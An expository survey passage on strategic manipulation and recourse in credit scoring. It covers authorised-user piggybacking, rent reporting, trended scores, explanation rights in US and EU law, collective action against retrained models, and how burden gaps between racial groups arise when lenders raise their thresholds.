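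The gains were large enough to change lending decisions. Among people with thin files and subprime scores (which lenders consider high risk), 46.8 percent moved up to near-prime and another 3.6 percent to prime. Among subprime borrowers who had been seriously late at least twice in the past two years, only 7.9 percent reached near-prime. So piggybacking mostly helps people with little credit history, and helps much less when a file already shows repeated serious late payments. That is good in a form of recourse, but many people with thin files will default, and the hypothetical card raised their scores too.

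These figures are close to an upper limit, because the imaginary card was older than 90 percent of real ones and the model gave authorised users full credit for it. People's actual authorised-user accounts raised their scores by an average of only half a point, or about 5 points for those with thin files. The data are also from 2003 and 2004. By 2010, the company behind the FICO score had reduced the weight of such accounts, and VantageScore, a rival created by the three big credit bureaus, ignored them.

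However, when Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without authorised-user accounts, it became slightly worse at predicting who would pay, and its accuracy generally fell more for people with thin or short credit histories. A likely reason is that most authorised users are relatives of the cardholder. A parent who adds a daughter to a card may also help her with a loan payment in a bad month, so the parent's good record is evidence that the daughter will repay, but it is no evidence about a stranger who paid a broker to be added.

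The daughter pays nothing for access, although her parent is liable for whatever she spends, while someone without a creditworthy relative has to buy access or go without.

### Adding rent and household bills

Many people who have never had a loan have paid rent for years. If the landlord or a reporting service sends those payments to a credit bureau, some credit scores can include them. The ABA Banking Journal reported in 2022 that two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, would take account of rent, utility and telephone payments when the credit file contains them. To have rent reported, the tenant may have to pay a fee and may need the landlord to cooperate.

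Adding these records counts as manipulation in the sense used here, but of all the ways to raise a score, it is the closest to correcting an error. It doesn't mislead the lender, who now has better evidence that the tenant was already paying on time.

The size of the benefit is harder to estimate. When US housing agencies began accepting VantageScore 4.0 for some mortgages in April 2026, HUD, the federal housing department, promised that the change would help millions of people who pay their rent to qualify. That was a political forecast, and Blattner and Nelson offer a more careful estimate of what better information in general could do. In their model of the US mortgage market, making scores as accurate for disadvantaged groups as for everyone else would reduce the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people lenders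 should have accepted already. Rent records would provide only part of the information needed to make scores that accurate.

When adding rent records is voluntary, tenants who pay on time have more reason to do it than tenants who pay late. If most reliable tenants eventually add theirs, lenders may start to treat a missing record as a warning, and tenants whose landlords won't cooperate will look riskier than they do now.

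### True records and false statements

In all these cases, the entries in the file are true. Overstating one's income on an application is a false statement, and in the US it is a federal crime to do so knowingly to influence a federally insured bank. It wouldn't raise a credit score, because the score doesn't include income, but it can affect the rest of the lender's decision.

Some practices are harder to classify. Customers of a piggybacking company tell no lies, but the arrangement exists only to make their file look like someone else's. Avery and colleagues noted in 2010 that the Federal Trade Commission had taken no action against the sellers. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Nairobi, mentions borrowers who change SIM cards or pay off one digital loan by taking another. A new SIM card presumably separates the borrower from debts recorded under the old number,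 so it hides a true record, while an authorised-user account adds one. Refinancing keeps the file clean for a while but leaves the debt in place, often with more interest. A borrower who refinances to get through a single bad month may still be a good risk, but one who does it every month probably isn't, and a lender that sees only the repaid loans can't distinguish between them.

### Scores that read many months

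Short-term changes have much less effect on scores that use past balances, known in the industry as trended data, as well as the latest one. Suppose a score used a simple average of utilisation over 24 months. (Real scores are more complicated and may also consider whether balances are rising or falling.) The two people with the $1,200 cheques were both at 50 percent for 23 months, and then one went to 26 percent and the other to 38. Their averages are 49.0 and 49.5 percent, so the 12-point gap between them shrinks to half a point. The woman who paid her bill early for one month would lower her average only from 38 to 36.5 percent.

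She can still get the full benefit if she pays early every month for two years. By then it is a habit, and a lender can learn more from a habit than from a single payment. Longer histories therefore make the score harder to change for people who can't keep up the new behavior.

Longer histories also make scores slower to change for people who deserve better ones. Suppose someone's utilisation rose to 50 percent because of a hospital bill, and they have now paid it down to 26 percent for good. A lender that requires 30 percent would accept them after a month if it used only the latest balance. With a 24-month average, they would have to wait 20 months. A longer history also doesn't by itself stop piggybacking, because a 16-year-old card comes with 16 years of good behaviour.

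As of December 2026, the US mortgage market is partway through a change to these scores. Most mortgage lenders plan to sell their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, so they use the scores those companies accept. For nearly 20 years that meant an older version of the FICO score, now called Classic FICO. Since September 2026, all approved lenders have been able to choose VantageScore 4.0 instead, which uses trended data. By VantageScore's own count, lenders used the new score for more than 20 percent of the mortgages securitised in October, up from 5 percent in September (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*).

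FICO's own trended score, FICO 10T, will take longer to arrive. For loans sold to the two companies, the regulator plans to begin a pilot in December 2027 and let all lenders use the score from September 2028, though the dates may change (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). The Federal Housing Administration, which insures many loans to first-time buyers, will accept both newer scores from January 2027. More than 70 mortgage lenders had signed up for FICO 10T by July 2026 (Finkelstein, 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*). For now, most new mortgages depend on a score that uses a snapshot of balances, so paying down a card just before applying should still raise it.

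Because two scores are in use, a rejected applicant can also leave her features alone and find a lender that uses the other score. Once quotes an executive at a large mortgage lender who has seen people with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a difference that could save a borrower thousands of dollars. The executive's company has an interest in promoting VantageScore, and the difference can go the other way. A loan originator told Once that people with thick files, including her, tend to score lower on VantageScore 4.0 than on Classic FICO. This is encouraging for a borrower with a thin file, who may be able to get a fairer decision from a different classifier by submitting a second application.

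### Disputing the file and asking for reasons

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer whose file contains a mistake can dispute it for free instead of using any of these methods. The credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, or 45 in some cases, and must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or can't verify. When this works, it is cheaper than opening a card and much faster than building two years of balances. It also corrects the record for every lender that uses the bureau.

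Borrowers can also game the dispute process. Because a bureau must delete what it can't verify, someone who paid late can dispute the entry and hope that the lender doesn't reply in time. If it works, an accurate entry disappears from the file and the person's score rises. Credit bureaus therefore have some reason to be suspicious of mass-produced disputes, but that suspicion makes investigations longer and less certain for people whose files contain genuine errors.

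If the file is accurate but the decision seems wrong, the applicant can start from the notice that US lenders owe anyone they refuse. PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* describes Regulation B as a set of rules that include how lenders communicate refusals. Lenders generally must send the notice within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and it may explain how to request the reasons instead of listing them. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. But the regulator's official commentary allows the lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, a notice may list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

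The saver could learn from a notice of this kind that their balances were too high relative to their limits, but not that 26 percent would have been low enough or that moving their $600 would have lowered the ratio that far. The law requires lenders to give reasons but not advice, and lenders have motives for keeping the exact threshold secret.

Regulation B changed in July 2026, but refused applicants are still entitled to reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes: the rule no longer recognises claims based on a policy's unequal effects, it narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and it restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists the same changes but is much more critical of them. The first change makes it harder to use the Act against a scoring rule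 that applies the same criteria to everyone but burdens one group more. The third restricts programmes that gave some people with little credit history another way to get credit.

EU law goes further towards telling people what would have changed the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In a 2025 case, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that a complicated formula would not be an adequate explanation. The company must explain which of her data it used and how, which it might do by showing how far different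 data would have changed the result.

That is essentially the counterfactual explanation that recourse researchers had proposed. The court offered it as one possible way to comply, so companies can comply in other ways. A company that claims trade secrecy can ask an authority or court to weigh its interests against the applicant's.

A newer EU law, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, adds a right to involve a person. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026, through national legislation in each member state, and cover most consumer loans but not mortgages. When a lender uses automated processing to assess someone's creditworthiness, the applicant can demand a clear explanation, present their case, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. This would help the borrower with the thin file more than a US dispute would, because she has no error to correct but could show a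 member of staff her payslips and three years of rent payments. The lender would have to review its decision but could leave it unchanged.

### Changing the model together

So far, each borrower has changed her own features or contested her own decision, and the classifier has stayed the same. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Overdorf and colleagues (2020) consider whether a group of people could change the classifier itself from outside. POTs, or "protective optimization technologies", are tools that let people counter the harm a system does without its operator's cooperation.

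In their lending example, a bank regularly retrains its model on its past loans. A group of volunteers takes out loans that the current model is willing to grant, and repays them. The volunteers choose loans and applicants that resemble the people the bank wrongly refuses, so that the next version of the model learns that such people repay. The problem is to choose the set of added loans $X_{\text{pot}}$, up to some maximum number, that solves

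$$\min_{X_{\text{pot}}} \sum_{(x,y) \in G} L(x, y; \theta^*) + \lambda R(\theta^*), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in X \cup X_{\text{pot}}} L(x, y; \theta).$$

The second expression describes the bank, which chooses the model settings $\theta^*$ that minimise its prediction loss $L$ on its old loans $X$ and the added ones. The first describes the volunteers, who want the retrained model to have a low loss on $G$, the poorer applicants (those with little money in their bank accounts) whom the bank wrongly refused. The term $R$ penalises changes to the predictions for other applications, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the volunteers give this penalty.

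Kulynych and colleagues simulated this with a well-known set of 1,000 German loan records, of which 70 percent ended in repayment. They trained a simple model on 800 of the records, and it predicted 75.5 percent of the rest correctly. Adding ten loans, or 1.25 percent of the training data, removed nine false negatives in the target group. The same addition removed seven when other people's loans also arrived before the bank retrained its model. The number of false negatives among everyone else didn't change on average.

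But false positives increased, so the bank would also have lent to more people who couldn't repay. The increase became steep with the seventh added loan, when the model's weight for the purpose of a loan began to change. A group that stopped at six would have avoided much of the damage, but it could know this only by running the same simulation. Kulynych and colleagues assume access to the bank's training data and to retrained versions of its model for this simulation, though they argue that an approximate copy might be good enough.

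Taking out a real loan also costs much more than adding a row to a dataset. If the same proportion were necessary at a bank with a million past loans, the volunteers would have to take out 12,500 loans and repay them with interest. The borrowers would need to have the right characteristics and already qualify for loans from the bank, and they would all have to pay on time, since a default would shift the model's predictions in the opposite direction.

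Every added loan is genuine, so the volunteers don't misreport anything. But they are a hand-picked sample, and their repayment record doesn't show how often the target group would repay. If the bank has underrated the group, the scheme makes the model more accurate. If it hasn't, the scheme leads the bank to make bad loans, and some borrowers will end up worse off. Kulynych and colleagues themselves worry that bringing poorer people into an expensive credit market can strip them of what they have in the long run.

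Later research looks for ways to act together that take less effort. *Fairness for the People, by the People* (Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) studies members of a minority who change the labels on their own data before a firm trains a model on it. In one example, job-seekers with informal training describe their skills differently so that a model learns to connect such training with those skills. The method picks the minority members who most resemble successful members of the majority and changes their labels from negative to positive. In a small illustration, changing six labels reduced the difference in error rates between the groups by more than 75 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy. Tests on larger datasets also showed substantial improvements.

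Borrowers can't easily copy this, because they don't supply their own labels. The lender records whether each loan was repaid, so a borrower can honestly change a default to a repayment only by repaying. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) considers the case where several groups edit their data at the same time and the firm trains on the mixture. In lending, one such group might be people who want the bank to overlook real signs of default.

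All these schemes depend on the institution retraining its model. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) avoids this by having users pool their queries to an image classifier, build a copy of it, and work out small changes that each member can make to their own images to get them labelled correctly. Borrowers would have trouble collecting the queries for a similar scheme, because a full credit application usually leaves an inquiry on the applicant's file. Collecting them would be much easier with lenders that offer a preliminary quote without recording an inquiry.

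## Why some groups pay more to have an error corrected

Two borrowers with equally thin credit files may pay very different amounts to build them up, depending on whether a parent can add the borrower to a credit card. When such differences correlate with race, sex or class, one group pays more than another to correct the same kind of error.

### Social burden and the burden gap

Milli and colleagues measure what a classifier costs the people it ought to accept. A person's burden is the cost of the cheapest change that gets them accepted,

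$$b_f(x) = \min_{x'\,:\,f(x')=1} c(x, x'),$$

which is zero for anyone the classifier $f$ accepts straight away. Social burden is the average over all qualified people,

$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}[\,b_f(x) \mid Y = 1\,],$$

where $Y = 1$ means qualified. The burden gap is one group's social burden minus another's.

Suppose a lender accepts scores of 60 or more, and each extra point costs an applicant 0.04 of the loan's value. In a group of ten qualified people, eight score above 60, one scores 50 and one scores 40. Reaching 60 would cost the last two 0.4 and 0.8, so the group's social burden is 1.2 divided by 10, or 0.12. In another group of ten qualified people, nine score above 60 and one scores 50, so the social burden is 0.04. The burden gap between the groups is 0.08.

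Milli and colleagues leave out unqualified people because a loan can harm someone who goes on to default, so making loans easier to get might not help them. Keswani and Celis measure the gap between groups both for qualified people and for everybody. The version for everybody is easier to compute, since a lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. But it mixes the cost of correcting errors with the cost of gaming, so a group with more unqualified members can have a higher average cost even if the classifier treats qualified members of both groups alike.

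The two papers also define the cost differently for people who give up. Keswani and Celis base it on best responses, so a person who does nothing because the change is too costly has a cost of zero. Milli and colleagues count what the change would have cost her. Suppose the rejected qualified people in one group all score 40 and those in another all score 30.

| Measure, per rejected person | Group at 40 | Group at 30 | Difference |
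|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost of getting accepted | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Cost people actually pay | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Utility lost compared with a correct decision | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

The group at 30 looks better off if we measure the costs people actually incur, even though none of its members gets a loan. Measuring lost utility avoids this problem but assumes that people respond optimally. Milli and colleagues prefer the full cost because its meaning doesn't depend on what people do.

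Keswani and Celis's proofs depart from their own definition by adding up the full distance to the threshold for everyone the classifier rejects. Their reported gaps must also be full costs, because some are far larger than 1, the value of acceptance, and nobody's best response costs more than that.

### Three causes that multiply

Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, split social burden into two factors:

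$$B = (1 - \text{TPR}) \times \mathbb{E}[\,c \mid Y = 1,\ f(x) = 0\,].$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people the classifier accepts, so $1 - \text{TPR}$ is the false-negative rate. The second factor is the average cost of getting accepted for the qualified people it rejects.

Research on fairness in recourse has concentrated on the cost per rejected person, and *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes a heavy focus on how that cost differs between groups. Barrainkua and colleagues object that the cost per rejected person can be the same in two groups of equal size even when the classifier rejects 1,000 people in one and 100 in the other.

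The average shortfall that wrongly rejected people must make up can even fall as a classifier gets worse. Suppose a classifier wrongly rejects 10 members of a group, each 20 points below the cutoff. A new version also wrongly rejects 30 others, each 4 points below it. The average shortfall drops from 20 points to 8, while the total rises from 200 points to 320.

If every point costs the same within a group, the group's average cost is its average shortfall times the cost per point. A gap between groups can therefore come from a difference in either factor, and doubling either one doubles the average cost.

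| Group | False-negative rate | Average shortfall | Price per point | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 20% | 10 points | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| More false negatives | 40% | 10 points | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Features further below the threshold | 20% | 20 points | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Higher price for the same change | 20% | 10 points | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| All three | 40% | 20 points | 0.08 | 0.64 |

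A group with all three disadvantages has eight times the burden of the comparison group. A typical rejected member of this group would have to pay 1.6, which is more than the loan is worth to her, so she will probably give up.

More false negatives and larger shortfalls often both arise because a group's qualified members have worse-looking features. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer that counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do people writing in a second language, so a careful non-native speaker can look like a careless native one. In content moderation, a filter that associates African American English with hate speech may wrongly reject more posts by Black authors and also require more changes to each post.

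Changing a feature can be harder for one group than another even if both groups have identical features. Milli and colleagues call a group disadvantaged in cost if every change costs it $\kappa$ times as much as it costs the other group, with $\kappa > 1$. In one of their examples, many universities let new parents of either sex stop the tenure clock for a year, and the gap between men's and women's tenure rates grew. The suggested explanation is that women still did more of the childcare, so men got more research done during the pause. In another example, wealthy users of a social network can buy followers to look influential, while others have to attract them.

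People can also face higher costs because they lack the cheapest option. Suppose gaining a point costs 0.01 by joining a parent's credit card and 0.04 by opening a new card. Opening a card costs everyone the same, but people whose parents have poor credit can't use the cheaper option, so each point costs them four times as much.

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) models groups that differ in which features they can change. Each person in its partly synthetic loan data can change only two features, and the likely pair depends on the person's group. The researchers found that taking these limits into account can reveal disparities between combinations of race and gender. But they chose the limits themselves, and they more often gave the *privileged* group income and savings, which are harder to change, and the other group the loan's amount and duration. A different choice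 could presumably have changed which group fared worse.

### Equal selection rates can leave a gap

Many fairness rules require a classifier to accept the same share of each group. Suppose a lender accepts half of each of two groups, and the people it rejects are on average 20 points short of the cutoff in group 0 and 10 points short in group 1. Averaged over all members, the shortfall is $0.5 \times 20 = 10$ points in group 0 and $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ points in group 1. The average shortfalls differ by 5 points even though the selection rates are equal.

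To generalise this, let $\tau_z$ be the threshold for group $z$ and $P_z$ the share of the group that the classifier rejects. Let $E_z$ be the average score of those rejected members, multiplied by $P_z$. A rejected person with score $x$ needs $\tau_z - x$ more points. Adding this up over everyone rejected and dividing by the size of the whole group gives $\tau_z P_z - E_z$. If each point costs one unit, the burden gap is therefore

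$$G = (\tau_0 P_0 - E_0) - (\tau_1 P_1 - E_1).$$

In the example, suppose both thresholds are 60 and the rejected members average 40 in group 0 and 50 in group 1. Then $E_0 = 20$, $E_1 = 25$, and $G = (30 - 20) - (30 - 25) = 5$.

Equal selection rates make $P_0$ and $P_1$ the same, but rejected people's distance below the threshold also depends partly on how spread out the scores are. If scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is at the median, rejected people are on average about 0.8 standard deviations short. With standard deviations of 20 and 10 points, the shortfalls are about 16 and 8 points. Since half of each group is rejected, the gap averaged over everyone in the groups is about 4 points.

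Keswani and Celis simulated two groups like these, with one group's scores always twice as spread out as the other's. They set a loose limit of 0.4 on the difference in selection rates, and the burden gap still grew as the scores spread out.

The identity also holds when $P_z$ and $E_z$ describe only qualified people, in which case $P_z$ is the false-negative rate. Equality of opportunity, which equalises true positive rates, therefore has the same weakness as a rule that equalises selection rates.

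Keswani and Celis's theorems extend this to prices that vary from point to point. Suppose an institution knows only that a point always costs at least $a$ and at most $b$. Writing $S_z$ for the shortfall $\tau_z P_z - E_z$, their bounds simplify to

$$a S_0 - b S_1 \;\le\; G \;\le\; b S_0 - a S_1.$$

In the example, $S_0 = 10$ and $S_1 = 5$. If a point costs between 0.03 and 0.05, the gap is between 0.05 and 0.35, so group 0 pays more. If a point costs between 0.02 and 0.06, the gap is between −0.1 and 0.5, so either group could pay more. The bounds determine which group pays more here only if $b$ is less than twice $a$, because group 0's shortfall is twice group 1's.

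This is useful when an institution has a rough idea of prices, and a second theorem allows different limits for each group. But the range can be very wide. When Keswani and Celis tried a quadratic cost on credit scores, their upper limit was 50 times the lower one. (The inequality they apply to their credit data also has a plus sign on the selection-rate term where the theorem gives a minus. The two versions agree when selection rates are equal.)

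### Credit scores of people who repay

Milli and colleagues looked for a burden gap in 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from a 2007 Federal Reserve report. The scores run from 0 to 100, and lenders typically required 58 for their best rates. As in Avery and colleagues' model, qualified borrowers are those who didn't later fall 90 days behind on any account.

Qualified Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than qualified White ones. For every score, the share of qualified borrowers below it was at least as high among Black people as among White people. This matters because a group's shortfall can also be written as

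$$\tau P - E = \int_0^{\tau} F(x)\,dx,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of the group scoring below $x$. If that share is larger at every score, the total is larger too, so any single threshold produces a gap against Black borrowers.

The size of the gap depends on how much it costs a borrower to raise their credit score by one point, which Milli and colleagues had to assume. They tried several costs, first the same for both groups and then higher for Black borrowers. The gap grew with the cost, with the ratio between the two groups' costs, and with the lender's threshold. They cite the wage gap as evidence that Black borrowers might face higher costs, since earning more is one way to reduce debt.

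Keswani and Celis drew about 116,000 White and 16,000 Black scores from the same Federal Reserve data and tested every pair of thresholds from 1 to 100. They assumed that raising a score by one point takes everyone one unit of effort. When both groups had the same threshold, the burden gap was never negative, and the classifier selected White people at a higher rate. Among pairs of thresholds with nearly equal selection rates, the gap ranged from −12 to 30 points.

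At equal selection rates, a negative gap means that the rejected Black people were closer to their threshold than the rejected White people to theirs. Equal selection rates therefore don't determine which group has the larger burden. However, the range overstates a real lender's choices. A classifier that rejects everybody has equal selection rates, and if both groups have the same threshold, its burden gap is the difference between their average scores. Keswani and Celis's test includes thresholds close to this extreme, which may account for the largest gaps.

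Those scores are from the early 2000s, but the difference among reliable payers persists. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. In 2020, the average VantageScore 4.0 (range 300 to 850) was 719 for White people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for Black people. The median Black person scored too low for a conventional mortgage.

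These averages include people who don't repay. Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, reports that the study compared people who had spotless repayment records both before and after they were scored. At age 25, Black people in this group scored on average more than 30 points lower than White people, and Hispanic people scored 13 points lower. The Black-White difference shrinks by more than half by middle age. Young Black borrowers who always pay are therefore likely to need more points than their White peers to reach a given threshold.

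This is hard to fix because the score is also biased in the opposite direction. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47 percent of White people. The score understates the average risk of Black borrowers, but it also gives lower scores to Black borrowers who always pay than to White borrowers who always pay.

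Both biases can occur together because the score reflects only part of the difference in default rates. If it reflected none of the difference, reliable payers in both groups would score the same, but a score of 650 would mean more risk in the group with more defaults. If it reflected all of it, 650 would mean the same risk in both groups, but reliable payers in the group with more defaults would score lower because their files look more like those of people who default. Horwich cites a theorem by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg that no score can remove both biases while default rates differ.

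Manipulation doesn't remove the conflict either. Penn and Patty (2026) point out in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* that manipulation doesn't change the true labels, so the difference in default rates remains.

This limits how far the earlier college example applies to lending. There, the accurate cut-off was lower for the disadvantaged group, so it also reduced that group's burden. A lender that set a separate threshold for each group purely for accuracy might choose a higher one for Black applicants, which would increase the burden on those who repay. But that depends on who applies. Bakker and colleagues note that Blattner and Nelson found no such difference in risk among mortgage applicants with the same score.

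### Income data with doubled costs

Keswani and Celis also tested classifiers with several features, using 2019 survey data on about 251,000 people in California. Of the people in their analysis, 93 percent were White and 7 percent Black. The classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. People could change their type of employer, their occupation or their working hours, at assumed costs of 100, 10 and 1 per unit. Keswani and Celis doubled all these costs for Black people.

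| Classifier | Black selection rate minus White | Burden gap |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | −0.11 | 2.23 |
| An existing fairness method | −0.08 | 1.88 |
| Constrained to equal selection rates | 0.01 | 1.12 |

Equalising selection rates halved the gap but didn't close it. (A classifier trained to shrink the gap itself brought it close to zero.)

The doubled costs alone could explain the remaining 1.12. If a point costs $k$ for White people and $2k$ for Black people, the gap is $k(2S_0 - S_1)$, where $S_0$ is the Black group's shortfall and $S_1$ is the White group's. Even if both groups had the same shortfall $S$, the gap would be $kS$, as large as the White group's whole burden. Keswani and Celis don't report the two burdens separately, so we can't tell from their result how much of the gap comes from the data rather than from the assumed doubling of costs.

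The task is also an awkward model of recourse. It treats occupation as a number a person can raise, which oversimplifies changing jobs. Working longer hours can actually increase someone's income, so some of these changes would be improvement rather than manipulation.

Barrainkua and colleagues ran a similar test without assuming that the same change took more effort for any group. They used an older, widely used income dataset and measured effort as the distance between a person's old and new features. They then applied a standard correction that equalises true positive rates between racial groups, and compared the groups' burdens under three methods of recommending changes.

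With one of these methods, the correction reduced the difference in true positive rates from 8 percentage points to zero. But the burden gap rose from 0.16 to 3.06, and the worst-off group's burden rose from 6.25 to 11.20. With the other two methods, the worst-off group's burden rose much less, and one of the burden gaps stayed at 0.01. The results varied a lot between the ten runs, so the exact increases are uncertain. Still, they show that a correction can make the classifier fairer by a standard measure while increasing the burden of recourse.

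A small gap isn't necessarily good either, because an institution can close a gap by making recourse harder for the advantaged group, which helps nobody. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the burden of the worst-off group, which rises if everyone is worse off. That measure is still an average over a group's members, whereas *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) examines individuals and shows that a fixed threshold inherently violates the principle that similar people should get similar treatment.

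### Looking for measured prices

Differences in credit scores between groups are well documented, but differences in cost are mostly assumed. Milli and colleagues chose a range of cost ratios, and Keswani and Celis chose a ratio of two. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) also assumes that one group has systematically lower costs.

A ratio of two is within reason, since the Kenyan phone experiment found the same ratio between people of high and low ability. But that ratio is between individuals, not groups such as men and women, and changing how one uses a phone is very different from repairing a credit file.

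Keswani and Celis suggest that institutions could estimate each group's cost of raising a score by observing what people do after a rejection, but this behavior would be hard to interpret. Members of one group may rarely raise their scores because doing so costs them a lot, because they don't know what to change, or because they have found another lender. When someone gives up, an observer can infer at most that the change seemed to cost that person more than it was worth.

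Some indirect evidence suggests that groups with lower scores pay more. Bakker and colleagues report that these groups use more of their available credit, are less able to cover unexpected needs, and rely more on payday loans and pawn shops. Someone with $600 in savings can lower her card balance before a loan application at almost no cost. If someone without savings borrows the $600 from a payday lender that charges $15 per $100, the same change costs her $90 and leaves her with a new debt.

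Past late payments may also make it harder to raise a credit score. By age 30, 73 percent of Black people and 36 percent of White people had a debt at least 90 days overdue on their credit report, most often an unpaid bill such as a phone or electricity bill. Even piggybacking helps much less once a file shows repeated serious late payments. A person who once left a phone bill unpaid but now pays everything on time may be qualified, yet have few quick ways to raise her score.

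In content moderation, even indirect evidence of how much effort it takes to correct an error is scarce. The survey of American social media users counted lost posts and accounts, and the tests of commercial classifiers counted wrongly flagged text, but neither recorded how long people spent rewording a post. These studies suggest that Black and transgender users have more posts wrongly flagged or removed, but they don't show whether each correction takes those users longer.

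## How institutions react, and what it costs the wrongly rejected

An institution that expects people to change their features can raise its threshold, hide its rule, stop giving advice, check what applicants tell it, or use features that take longer to change, as credit scores based on many months of balances do. Any of these may keep out people who would default, but it can also make a wrongful rejection harder or impossible to correct.

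### Raising the threshold

The lender with a threshold of 60 can offset the 25 points that applicants can add to their scores by raising its threshold to 85. It then stops lending to people whose original scores were between 35 and 60, most of whom would default if the scores are reasonably accurate.

The table shows how this affects four qualified applicants when each point costs 0.04 of the loan's value. The middle threshold is a compromise.

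| Starting score | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 73 | Threshold of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Pays 0.80 | Gives up (cost 1.32) | Gives up (cost 1.80) |
| 50 | Pays 0.40 | Pays 0.92 | Gives up (cost 1.40) |
| 70 | Pays nothing | Pays 0.12 | Pays 0.60 |
| 90 | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Social burden | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The applicant at 70 used to get the loan without doing anything, but getting it now costs her 0.6. The applicant at 50 could previously have corrected the lender's mistake at a cost of 0.4. The correction would now cost 1.4, more than the loan is worth to her, so she remains a false negative.

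Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. They assume that people must pay to look more likely to be qualified, that looking better still costs more, and that looking worse is free. Any classifier then works like a threshold $\tau$ on the probability of being qualified. If nobody manipulates, the most accurate threshold is $\tau_0 = 0.5$. If people do, then

$$U(\tau) > U(\tau_0) \;\Rightarrow\; B(\tau) > B(\tau_0),$$

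where $U$ is the institution's accuracy after people respond and $B$ is social burden. A threshold below $\tau_0$ would only let in more people who are probably unqualified, so any gain in accuracy has to come from a higher one, and a higher threshold means a longer move for everyone below it.

Accuracy rises as the threshold increases to $\tau^*$, then falls. In the lending example, $\tau_0$ corresponds to a score of 60 and $\tau^*$ to 85. Above 85, the lender rejects people who would probably repay and the burden keeps growing, so nobody gains. Between 60 and 85, the theorem doesn't determine which threshold to choose. Milli and colleagues think most institutions should choose a threshold between these two scores, and give the example of an aid organisation after a disaster. The people who need help lack the means to prove it, but gaming uses up supplies that others need.

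A threshold in the middle can also be stable. Suppose the lender uses 73, and everyone who started between 48 and 73 moves to exactly 73. If starting scores are evenly spread, and the chance of repaying rises linearly with starting score, reaching 50 percent at 60, slightly more than half of the people at 73 will repay. A lender that takes their behaviour as given has no reason to move its threshold just above 73, because it would lose more good customers than bad ones. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing course alone. Milli and colleagues prove that the equilibrium thresholds form a range, and that the strictest is $\tau^*$, the threshold a fully strategic lender would announce.

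*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* is less encouraging about where lenders end up. In its baseline simulation, a repaid loan earns the lender 10, a default loses 50, and half of the borrowers are good. Moderate lenders can't detect faking, while strict lenders accept only good borrowers who have paid to look even better. From every starting point tested, all the lenders became strict, all the good borrowers paid, and all the bad ones faked without success. The lenders then classify everyone correctly, so a report on their accuracy would show no problem. Moderate lending could survive only if more than 83 percent of borrowers were good. Even when 85 percent were good, only 15 percent of starting points led to moderate lending.

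The strict threshold works only if qualified people move as far as the lender expects. Loss-averse people like those described earlier move at most 12.5 points, so they can reach 85 only if they start at 72.5 or above. Those who start between 60 and 72.5 would have been approved under the old threshold but are now rejected. If many applicants are like this, the strict threshold creates new false negatives and may be less accurate than the one it replaced. Milli and colleagues suggest raising the threshold gradually, since people take time to learn a rule. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

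The theorem also assumes the lender's information is fixed. Better information, such as a record of rent payments, can both improve accuracy and reduce the burden.

### Unequal costs and a single threshold

A higher threshold usually widens the burden gap between groups. Suppose the four applicants in the table belong to one group, and a second group has the same scores but twice the cost per point. The second group's burden is always double, so the gap equals the first group's burden and grows from 0.30 at a threshold of 60 to 0.95 at 85. If instead both groups have the same cost per point but each member of the second group scores 10 points lower, the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.35. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap grows in both situations, though the second proof requires a condition on costs that linear costs satisfy. Their result counts the full cost of acceptance. If we count only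 the utility people lose, the gap can shrink again, because everyone loses the full value of the loan when nobody can reach the threshold.

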